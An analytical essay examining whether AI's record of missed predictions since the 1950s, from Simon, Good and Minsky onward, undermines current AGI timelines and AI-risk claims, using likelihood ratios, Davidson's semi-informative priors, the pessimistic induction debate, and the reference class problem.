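# Whether AI's history of overpromising is good evidence against present claims about AGI and AI risk

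## The argument and the predictions it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person. Researchers have predicted such a system since the 1950s, and the dates given in the best-known early forecasts passed without it. Many people conclude that if experts were wrong in the 1960s and oversold their work again in the 1980s, then present claims that AGI is close, or that it could cause a catastrophe, are probably wrong too, or at least deserve little weight. This is the argument from past overpromising. Overpromising here means publicly predicting AI abilities by a date, or with a confidence, that events did not bear out.

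Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who began graduate work in AI in January 1976, gives a short version of the argument in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). He writes that he has seen many cycles of hype and crash in AI and robotics, and that "this time around is the craziest". In each cycle, he says, enthusiasts assumed that a few technologies would deliver every ability anyone might want. Today those technologies are large models trained on massive data sets, and humanoid robots. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes a similar point, that grand stories of an imminent revolution have accompanied AI for seventy years, often with an apocalyptic undertone. Patrick Grady has built a public archive of dated forecasts, some refuted and some still open. His stated purpose, reprinted in The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, is "neither ridicule nor vindication"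 but to let people view present predictions in context.

### What the argument claims

Few of those who use the argument write it out. In full it would go something like this:

1. Since the 1950s, experts have publicly claimed that machines with human-level intelligence were close, and those claims failed.
2. Present claims about AGI and its dangers are claims of the same kind.
3. So present claims are probably false, or deserve little weight.

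This argument is inductive, so its strength is limited by how bad the record of past predictions is and how closely present claims resemble them. People use it to support quite different conclusions, and the record does not support them all equally.

The modest conclusion is that AGI is not near. The history consists mostly of predicted dates that were missed, so it bears directly on this conclusion.

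A bolder conclusion is that today's methods will never produce AGI. *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, published in Scientific American in 2020, describes how a science writer came to a similar view. In 1984 the writer edited an article in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace lawyers, doctors and financial experts. A slump in AI followed. When the writer asked him in 1998 how the forecast had held up, Hayes-Roth laughed and replied, "You've got a mean streak." By 2020 the writer had decided that machines would never equal human intelligence, but called this a guess and a hope. A missed deadline shows that the methods of the day did not do the job in the time allowed. Extending that verdict to a new method requires an argument about that method. Brooks argues that physical care of the elderly requires force sensing and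 control that no current robot has, and he doubts that more training data will supply it. He may be right, but this is an engineering argument, and it would be just as strong if nobody had made predictions about AI in 1960.

Some writers also conclude that people can ignore risk claims, meaning claims that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, up to human extinction. A writer for Reason (2023) listed failed prophecies and concluded that readers should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt". The list included Bertrand Russell telling *Playboy* in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century, and Paul Ehrlich predicting that famine would kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s. The political scientist John Mueller argues similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). His examples include the British prime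 minister who expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, Hans Morgenthau's 1979 declaration that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war, and the alarms over Japan, China and terrorism. None of these examples is a claim about AI. This version of the argument therefore replaces the first premise with one about failed warnings in general, and no longer relies on the misjudgements of AI's founders.

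### Two booms and two winters

The field of artificial intelligence got its name from a 1955 funding proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a two-month summer project, which took place at Dartmouth College in 1956. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, regards the phrase as a marketing term from its first use, saying it tied together diverse problems, appealed to the funder and set the group apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. The proposal rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Researchers in symbolic AI, the dominant approach of the following decades, tried to do this by writing explicit rules and symbols for a machine to manipulate.

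Early programs proved theorems and played board games, and some of the founders thought the rest of human intelligence would follow fairly soon. Part of their confidence came from a theory about chess. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading figure in the field, and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the first generation had believed great chess playing contained the core of human intellectual behaviour, so whoever worked out how to make a machine play great chess would also have that core. Some also expected to learn within years how the human mind works.

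AI research suffered several setbacks between 1966 and 1974. An official committee reported in 1966 that useful machine translation was not in prospect. In a 1969 book, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on simple neural networks, which are programs made of connected units that learn the strengths of their connections from data. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report that led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding at about the same time. Historians usually call the years that followed the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fell after disappointed expectations. But Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, counted roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes".

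The boom came from expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from specialists in a narrow field. One of them, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical firm DuPont had a hundred expert systems in use and five hundred in development. Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" plan for intelligent computers in 1981, and the United States and Britain started their own programmes in response. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988, then shrank. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM, describes the second winter as lasting through the 1990s and into the early 2000s.

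AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" before the second one arrived. At a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the excitement, the moderator Drew McDermott described a deep unease among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that expectations might be too high and could lead to disaster. McDermott urged the audience to prevent an "AI Winter" by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". The argument from past overpromising is therefore at least forty years old, and its early users were AI scientists who were right about their own field on that occasion.

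### What Simon, Good and Minsky predicted

The most careful check of the early predictions is Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many of the famous predictions to their original sources. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was. He had earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, so a reader might suspect him of wanting the old hype to look small. But he quotes the predictions at length, including several that are damning.

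Three men made most of the predictions the argument rests on. Herbert Simon was a founder of symbolic AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics. I. J. Good was a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker. Marvin Minsky co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 |
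| 1957 | Simon | Machines will handle problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" | In "a visible future" |
| 1959 | Good | "a really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2": about 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| 1962 | Good | Machines that design better machines, and an "explosive development in science" | 1978 |
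| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine", surpassing any person at everything intellectual, is "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years |

Every date here has passed, and no machine met its forecast on time. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Deep Blue could do nothing else of note, so the theory behind the prediction failed. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good moved his date for superhuman machines back by sixteen years. He was learning that the problem was harder than he had thought, though not fast enough. He also attached error bars and odds to his guesses, which Simon and Minsky did not. His 1959 guess was conditional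 on somebody building the machine within a century, which he rated only "odds on".

Simon's sentence about "any work that a man can do" is probably the one people quote most, but Muehlhauser thinks they misread it. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the sentence comes from a passage about the division of labour between people and machines. Simon expected the division to follow comparative advantage, with machines taking the tasks where their edge over people was greatest and people keeping those where it was smallest. People would still do work that requires flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with some unstructured problem solving and some face-to-face service.

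However, the context helps Simon less than that. Comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so it applies even where one party is better at everything, and people can go on doing jobs that machines are able to do. The longer passage shows that Simon imagined most people still at work in 1980, but it doesn't change his claim about what machines would be able to do, which was badly wrong.

Retelling has still exaggerated Simon's prediction. In a Communications of the ACM column about exaggeration in AI, a historian writes that in 1960 Simon predicted "general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade." That halves the time Simon allowed and replaces a machine that could do people's work with one that surpasses them.

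### The quotation in *Life*

The most extreme early forecast is attributed to Minsky, who may never have made it. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable.

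Minsky denied saying it. McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, who both wrote histories of AI, report that he issued a written rebuttal at the time. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a good deal of time with Darrach for the article, told McCorduck that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or wholly out of context. Darrach also claimed to have seen the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said the team was switching computers during that period and demonstrated nothing. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described Shakey as able to roam the moon for months by itself, when by Crevier's account it could barely manage a straight corridor.

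None of this quite proves that Minsky was misquoted. He had an obvious motive to disown the remark once it had proved wrong, and nobody seems to have produced a copy of the rebuttal. He later said that he had really shared McCarthy's view that hard work would bring an intelligent machine in "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser could trace McCarthy's use of that line back only to 1977 and Minsky's only to 1981. It is sensible to leave the *Life* quotation out of the count. The case against Minsky hardly needs it, since he wrote the 1967 sentence himself and published it in a book.

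### Whether the field shared their optimism

Three men's confident predictions don't show that the whole field was confident. Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, had a reputation at least equal to theirs and was far more careful. In 1961 he said that attempts to simulate thought had met with only qualified success, and that pattern recognition or translation might need a new type of computer that would be hard to invent. Two years later he considered what people would do if machines became smarter and began to take over. He judged that problem to be "a long way in the future" and thought that perhaps nobody would ever have to face it.

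At the same 1961 event, McCarthy told John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false" because it took no account of progress. Pierce, who had begun by saying he was no computer expert, answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM machine would one day be able to read, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to collect. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. He reckoned this left about fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners, though he wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the AI methods of the day.

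*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise describes the early hype as the work of a few prominent voices, but it relies on Muehlhauser for this, so it isn't independent evidence. Muehlhauser is fairly tentative about the claim. Most early AI papers give no timetable. Perhaps the researchers were doubtful and saw no reason to write about it, or they agreed with Simon and had other things to publish. Muehlhauser found no pessimistic forecaster among the AI scientists apart from Shannon. Some second-hand evidence also suggests that the optimism was more widespread. The roboticist Hans Moravec reported that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the "then-plausible" aim of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years.

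The only numerical evidence is a 1972 survey, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the following year. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence, but they were not asked how confident they were. Of these, 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding).

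Defenders and critics of the field can both use these numbers. Nearly three quarters of the respondents rejected the sort of timetable that Simon had offered, and the largest group chose an answer that no event has yet contradicted. But the 59% who expected human-level machines within fifty years, by 2022, were too early, some of them by decades. The typical researcher of 1972 was therefore much more cautious than the famous quotations suggest, but still too optimistic. The survey was also taken after the disappointments had begun. A survey from 1962 might have looked different, but there was none, and Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

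### What the 1980s boom was about

People who argue from past overpromising usually count two rounds of failure. Muehlhauser's reading of the second makes it much less relevant to AGI. He thinks, while calling the evidence mixed, that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about commercially useful programs for narrow tasks. Older researchers had learned from the failure of the 1960s forecasts and were warning younger ones not to repeat it. In the collection of dated forecasts he examined, only three from 1971 to 1992 concern human-level AI, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power, which has little to do with expert systems.

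The business press fits this reading better than one might expect. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by asking whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but it was mostly about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. By 1984, even Minsky was telling the public to calm down. The same journalist reported that year that Minsky and Roger Schank, another senior AI researcher, thought expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computing had made practical.

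Hayes-Roth's forecast about lawyers and doctors shows that predictions about "narrow" AI could still be ambitious. Replacing the experts in several professions would have transformed the economy, and investors lost money on hopes of that kind. The second winter is therefore good evidence that people overrate what a working AI product will soon do for business. It is much weaker evidence about AGI forecasts, because few people in the 1980s were making any. For AGI forecasts, the first premise rests mainly on one episode, from 1956 to the early 1970s, and on scattered forecasts from later decades.

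### Collections of predictions

The best-known attempt to measure the record uses those later forecasts. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. The most common guess put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents this last result as a persistent bias in which experts place AGI about two decades away whenever they are asked.

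That is the old joke about AI always being twenty years off, with data behind it. The data are thinner than they look. Contractors working with MIRI had put the underlying collection together, and Muehlhauser sorted a version of it containing 65 forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s to discuss subjects such as the technological singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence runs away from human control or understanding. A further 23 came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up about 70% of the total. (Muehlhauser counts the remainder as 29, which would bring the sum to 75; 19 would fit.)

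Most of the Kruel interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the circle of 1990s futurists. The searchers therefore found many of the forecasts in their own circles. Muehlhauser suggests they might have collected a fairly different set if they had moved among machine-learning researchers instead. In his own reading, he also found several qualifying forecasts that were missing from the collection. The collection has so few entries from before the 1990s that it can hardly establish what experts in every decade have said.

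Grady's archive is limited in a different way because it includes only forecasts that have failed or are still open, and leaves out those that came true. It can show that prominent people have often been wrong, but the argument depends on the proportion of forecasts that fail, which cannot be calculated from such a list.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the first premise. Some of the most eminent people in early AI publicly predicted human-level machines by specific dates and were wrong by decades. Most of the researchers who answered the 1972 survey made less dramatic predictions but were also wrong by decades. The evidence does not show that the whole field has promised AGI within twenty years in every decade since Dartmouth.

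### The claims now at issue

Present forecasts have shorter time horizons than almost any in the old record. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). He means a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, which is an easier target than matching the best human specialists.

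Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, which points to 2028 or 2029. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years. He says "I'm updating nearer and nearer," whereas Good's predicted date moved later as the 1960s went on.

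A prominent current claim about AI risk comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month (*AISN #81*). The estimate therefore concerns systems that do not exist yet, and it depends partly on how soon they arrive. To that extent, a poor record of predicting when AI will arrive also counts against it.

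Mueller, who attacks the 10% figure without naming anyone, also accuses alarmists who use it of caginess. Morgenthau said that nothing could prevent a nuclear war, and his claim became less credible as years passed without one. Mueller argues that an alarmist who says 10% runs no such risk, and can claim to have been "90 percent right" if humanity is still here in ten years. Events could indeed prove Simon wrong in 1967 and count somewhat against Legg's forecast at the end of 2027, whereas anyone with an estimate near 10% already expects humanity to survive the decade.

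## How much a failed prediction should lower belief in the next one

Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion by the end of 1967, and none was. He may have been a poor judge of how fast computers would improve, chess may have been harder than it looked, or both. Poor judgment would be a reason to trust Simon's later predictions less, whereas the difficulty of chess would be a reason to expect a longer wait for a computer champion no matter who predicts one. People could have learned that chess was harder than it looked even if Simon had made no prediction.

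### What a prediction is worth as evidence

A prediction is good evidence if the forecaster would be much more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within twenty years, which is odds of one to four. A forecaster then predicts that it will arrive in that time. The listener thinks the forecaster would predict this 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives three to four, or about 43%.

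Now suppose the listener discovers that the forecaster has said "AGI within twenty years" at every opportunity since 1960, and would say it whatever the state of the research. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the forecast is not evidence either way. The listener should go back to 20%, but has no reason to go below it.

The argument from past overpromising concludes that present claims are "probably false, or deserve little weight". A poor forecasting record supports only the second conclusion. If the forecasters' claims deserve no weight, they give people no reason to change their view of AGI, whether they already thought it likely or unlikely on other grounds.

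Discounting a forecaster can still lower a listener's confidence a lot, if that confidence came from the forecaster. In the example, it falls by 23 percentage points. Someone who expects AGI soon only because the heads of AI companies say so should give up most of that expectation after deciding that these executives, who have money at stake, would say so regardless.

A single failure can do much of this damage. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be careful or to always predict AGI within twenty years. A careful forecaster would make that prediction 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false. Before any failure, hearing the prediction would raise the listener's belief in it from 20% to about 30%. But a forecaster who always makes the prediction is ten times as likely as a careful one to make it when it is false, so after one failure the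 odds are ten to one that the forecaster always makes it. Hearing the same prediction again would then raise the listener's belief from 20% to only about 21%.

This lesson applies to a particular forecaster, so Simon's mistakes count against Shane Legg or Demis Hassabis only if they make their forecasts in much the same way he did. What the forecaster says also matters. If experts always put AGI about twenty years away, as the old joke goes, we learn very little when they say "twenty years." But an expert who said "twenty years" for decades and now says "three" has broken the habit that made the old forecasts worthless. The new forecast may be worthless too, but a critic would need a different reason to dismiss it.

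### Forecasters who are worse than chance

A prediction should lower a listener's belief only if the forecaster is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. Suppose a forecaster would predict AGI within twenty years 30% of the time when that was true and 60% of the time when it was false. The likelihood ratio is then one half, so a listener who had put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 20% should lower it to about 11% after hearing the prediction.

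A long list of misses doesn't show that a forecaster is worse than chance. Someone who had announced every January since 1957 that AGI would arrive that year would have been wrong about seventy times, but their next announcement would still have a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would make it whether or not AGI was near. To establish that AI researchers are worse than chance, a critic would have to show that they are more optimistic when AGI is far away than when it is near.

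The AI winters are weak evidence that loud optimism means researchers are about to run into the limits of their methods. Excitement ran high before funding collapsed, but there are only two cases, and the boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. Nobody knows how AI researchers talk when AGI really is close, because no one has yet been able to look back on such a period.

### How hard the goal has turned out to be

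People who ignore every forecast still have to account for the decades in which researchers tried and failed to build AGI. The most detailed attempt to work out what to infer from those decades is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2021. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. He asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. His definition of AGI is slightly stricter than the usual one because it also requires the system to cost no more than a person doing the same work.

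Simply dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts gives a probability of zero to anything that has not happened yet, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids this problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years up to the end of 2020, that chance is 1/66, and the chance of at least one success in the following sixteen years is about 20%.

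Laplace's rule gives implausibly high chances of AGI when applied to 1956. With no failures yet on the record, the scientists at Dartmouth should have given even odds to AGI within a year, and 91% to AGI within ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. The rule leaves out the well-known fact that ambitious research hardly ever succeeds in the first year. Because its starting estimate is far too high, its estimate after 64 failures is still too high.

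Davidson therefore lets the user choose the starting point by setting two numbers. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. The number of virtual successes is how many imaginary successes the record starts with, and the higher it is, the less each failure lowers the estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the record starts at one success in 300 imaginary years, and 64 real failures lower the estimate to 1/364. With ten virtual successes, the record starts at ten in 3,000, and the same failures lower the estimate only to 10/3,064, or about 1/306. Davidson thinks ten makes the estimate far too slow to change and prefers a number between a half and one.

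The rest is short algebra. Write the first-trial probability as 1/X and use one virtual success. After n failed years, the chance that the next year also fails is (X + n − 1)/(X + n). To get the chance that m years in a row all fail, multiply m fractions of this kind together. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving (X − 1 + n)/(X − 1 + n + m). The chance of success at some point in those m years is whatever remains:

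m / (X − 1 + n + m)

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule. The table shows the chance of success within sixteen years for several starting points, first with no failures on the record and then with 64.

| First-trial probability | 16-year chance with no failures | 16-year chance after 64 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
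| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure should greatly lower the estimate of someone who began with Laplace's optimism, but only slightly lower that of someone who began with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The second person expected about an even chance of success within the first 299 years, so 64 years without success should not shock them.

Suppose a reader in 1960 gave an even chance to Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. By the same formula, that reader should have put the chance for the next twenty years at one in three in 1980, one in four in 2000 and one in five in 2020. Sixty years of failure should have made the reader much less confident, but it would not have been enough to make AGI in the next twenty years seem absurd.

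Davidson favours a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as a best guess, after comparing AGI with earlier ambitious technologies and a few other kinds of case. He concludes that the failure to build AGI so far "is not strong evidence" for a low chance of AGI by 2036. An estimate much below 5% must rest mostly on something else, such as a belief that AGI was always going to take many centuries. The failures do rule out great confidence that AGI will come very soon, if that confidence rests only on an optimistic initial estimate.

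This result helps in judging the argument from past overpromising, but it depends mostly on the first-trial probability, and Davidson calls all the arguments for choosing that probability "fairly weak". A sceptic who prefers 1/3000 gets about a 0.5% chance of AGI in the sixteen years after 2020. The formula can't prove this sceptic wrong, but it implies that nearly all of the sceptic's doubt comes from the probability chosen for 1956, and very little from the failures since.

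The calculation uses no predictions. The 64 years without AGI would count just as much if Simon, Good and Minsky had never given a date. Someone who has already lowered their estimate because AGI did not arrive by 2020 should not lower it again because Simon said it would arrive by 1980, since the count already includes the years up to 1980. Simon's missed date is still a reason to trust Simon less.

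### Objections to the model

A yearly lottery is a poor model of research, because scientists build on earlier work and AGI had no real chance of arriving in 1957. Davidson accepts this and tries a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements. If the chance of success within the first hundred years stays the same, the 4.2% rises to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because the model shifts probability away from the early years, when success was out of the question.

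That version assumes nobody knows how many of the achievements are still missing, but sceptics often say they do know. If two independent pieces are missing and researchers have worked on both since 1956, even Laplace's generous rule gives only a 4% chance of getting both by 2036. With three missing pieces, the chance is 0.8%. This is probably the best way to get from past failure to a very low estimate, but it depends heavily on the pieces being independent. If researchers had already solved 997 of a thousand problems, the calculation would not raise the odds of solving the last three. The estimate also requires an argument that particular abilities are missing and hard to supply, such as Rodney Brooks's argument about force sensing in robots.

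Years may also be the wrong thing to count. Davidson tried counting growth in the total amount of AI research, which raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and growth in the computing power used for the largest AI systems, which raised it to 15%. Computing power also affects how many of the failures should count. Davidson estimates that a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to the human brain's in about 2000. If AGI needs that much, researchers in the 1960s could not have succeeded however good their ideas were, and their failure is weak evidence about what researchers can do now. Starting the count in 2000 raises the 2036 estimate for a first-trial probability of 1/100 from 8.9% to 12%.

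A sceptic could instead start the count much earlier, since people wanted machines to do their work long before AI existed as a field. Davidson tried starting in 5000 BC, giving less weight to years with little technological progress. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate was still about 3%.

Another objection is that the basic model assumes AGI is possible, so enough years of effort will always produce it. If a person thinks AGI might be impossible, each failed year also makes impossibility a little more likely, so the failures count for more. Davidson illustrates this with a button that makes a popping sound on either 80% or 1% of presses, depending on the result of an earlier coin toss. After one silent press, the chance that it is the 80% kind should fall from 50% to about 17%.

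Davidson calculated the effect for someone who began with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that belief rises to 23% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the belief rises to 67%, and the chance of AGI falls from 18% to 5.9%. That is lower than the 7.9% for someone who started at 1/50. If AGI were possible and as easy as a first-trial probability of 1/10 implies, somebody would almost certainly have built it by now, so its absence suggests that it is impossible.

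The objection is correct, but it has a large effect only on people who began with high expectations. Within Davidson's preferred range, the biggest drop is from 8.9% to 6.3%. Davidson also argues that the initial belief that AGI is impossible should be small, because human beings show that general intelligence can exist.

The most serious limitation, which Davidson chose, is that the person in isolation never learns what AI systems can do. The model would give the same answer whether programs had made no progress since 1956 or were one small step from AGI. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust after looking at the technology, and warned in 2021 that its short-term figures were too high because the best systems of the day fell well short of AGI.

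Davidson combined the different ways of counting, allowed for some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%. If AGI had not arrived by 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%. That year has passed, but it would be a mistake to quote 4.6% against Legg's forecast of a better-than-even chance before 2028, because Legg can see what present systems do, unlike the person in isolation.

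### The same argument about scientific theories

Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether science's past failures discredit present science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces the dispute to Paris in the 1890s. In 1895 the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt because it had failed to change "the face of the world" as promised. The physiologist Charles Richet replied that science had promised nothing and had changed the world anyway. He also cited a prediction that had proved too pessimistic. In 1823 two scientists had written that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, but forty years later chemists had isolated haemoglobin.

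The modern version is the "pessimistic induction", and its best-known source is Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Laudan argued against treating a theory's success as good evidence that it is at least roughly true. He listed theories that had worked well in their day but that scientists later abandoned, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of burning and the aether that was supposed to carry light. He reckoned that for every successful past theory whose main concepts still seem to refer to real things, one could find "half a dozen" whose concepts do not.

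Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, objected that this sort of counting neglects the base rate, meaning the share of all proposed theories that are true. Suppose scientists have proposed ten true theories and a thousand false ones, and that nine of the true theories and fifty of the false ones succeed. Successful false theories then outnumber successful true ones by more than five to one, close to Laudan's estimate, but only because so many false theories were proposed. Success is still strong evidence that a theory is true, because 90% of the true theories succeed and only 5% of the false ones do, a likelihood ratio of 18.

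The base rate is even more lopsided for forecasts of AGI. AGI had not arrived by late 2026, so everyone who predicted it within twenty years at any time before late 2006 was wrong. Even a forecaster with superb judgement, who hardly ever made this prediction when it was false, would have been wrong every time they made it in that period. We therefore can't tell from a list of failed forecasts whether the forecasters had good judgement or none.

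The 1972 survey of computer scientists gives some idea of how many experts avoided the mistake. Of those who answered, 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years. If every respondent would have expected them had they really been coming, the likelihood ratio for such a forecast would be 100/27, or about 3.7. If only 27% would have, it would be 1. We can't work out the actual ratio from the survey, because it records opinion only at a time when the prediction was false. It is also one small survey, and today's researchers may be better or worse judges, but it suggests that a forecast from that group could have been some evidence that such machines were coming.

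Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, defends Laudan on two grounds that also apply to AI. One is that Lewis's calculation requires a count of the theories that were both false and unsuccessful, and nobody can say whether to count only the proposals of eminent scientists or everything that ever appeared in a journal. Forecasts raise the same difficulty, since most AI researchers never published a date and a critic has to decide whether their silence counts as caution. A survey, unlike a collection of famous quotations, avoids this problem by asking everyone in a chosen group.

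Saatsi also argues that Laudan did not need to show that present theories are false. Laudan wanted to show that a theory's success is not a good reason to think it true, and that could hold even if every present theory were true. On this reading, the pessimistic induction resembles the claim that AGI forecasts deserve little weight. Concluding that the forecasts are probably false would require some further reason to think AGI is far off.

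Ignoring base rates can mislead optimists too. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* recounts that Colin Howson made the same charge in 2000 against philosophers who infer from the success of science that its theories are true. An investor in 1986 could have seen how much money the expert system R1 was saving and concluded that human-level AI was close. How strongly a useful program suggests that AGI is near also depends on how many useful programs appeared when AGI was decades away.

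Saatsi also discusses the philosopher Marc Lange's warning about counting failures. If the membership of a company's ten-member board has changed 240 times in ten years, a new member might expect to be out within weeks, even though all the turnover may have been in one seat. Saatsi thinks this doesn't weaken Laudan's argument, which is not about how soon theories will be replaced. But it does apply to lists of failed AI predictions, where a few people can account for many of the entries. I. J. Good made four of the eight best-known early forecasts by Simon, Good and Minsky, and three of those were successive attempts to date the same event.

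## Choosing which past cases to compare with

Shane Legg's forecast of minimal AGI before 2028 belongs with other predictions that human-level AI would arrive by a certain date, and all of those whose dates have passed were wrong. It also concerns a goal that a large scientific field is openly pursuing, and such fields have often succeeded. These two descriptions put the forecast in different reference classes (sets of past cases to compare it with), which have different base rates of success. Anyone who argues from past overpromising has chosen a class, usually without giving a reason.

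### One case, many base rates

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a case belongs to class A, in which 5% of attempts succeeded, and also to class B, in which 60% did. Both figures can be correct. Probability theory has rules for calculating with either figure, but none for deciding which one is the probability for this case. Using only cases that belong to both classes may leave very few to compare with. Each further detail shrinks the class, until the only member left is the case in question, whose outcome is unknown.

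*Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of estimating how long Kim Jong Un will live. The life expectancy of North Korean men is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators of small countries might be a better comparison. An even better comparison would be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and was later killed, but Kim is the only such dictator.

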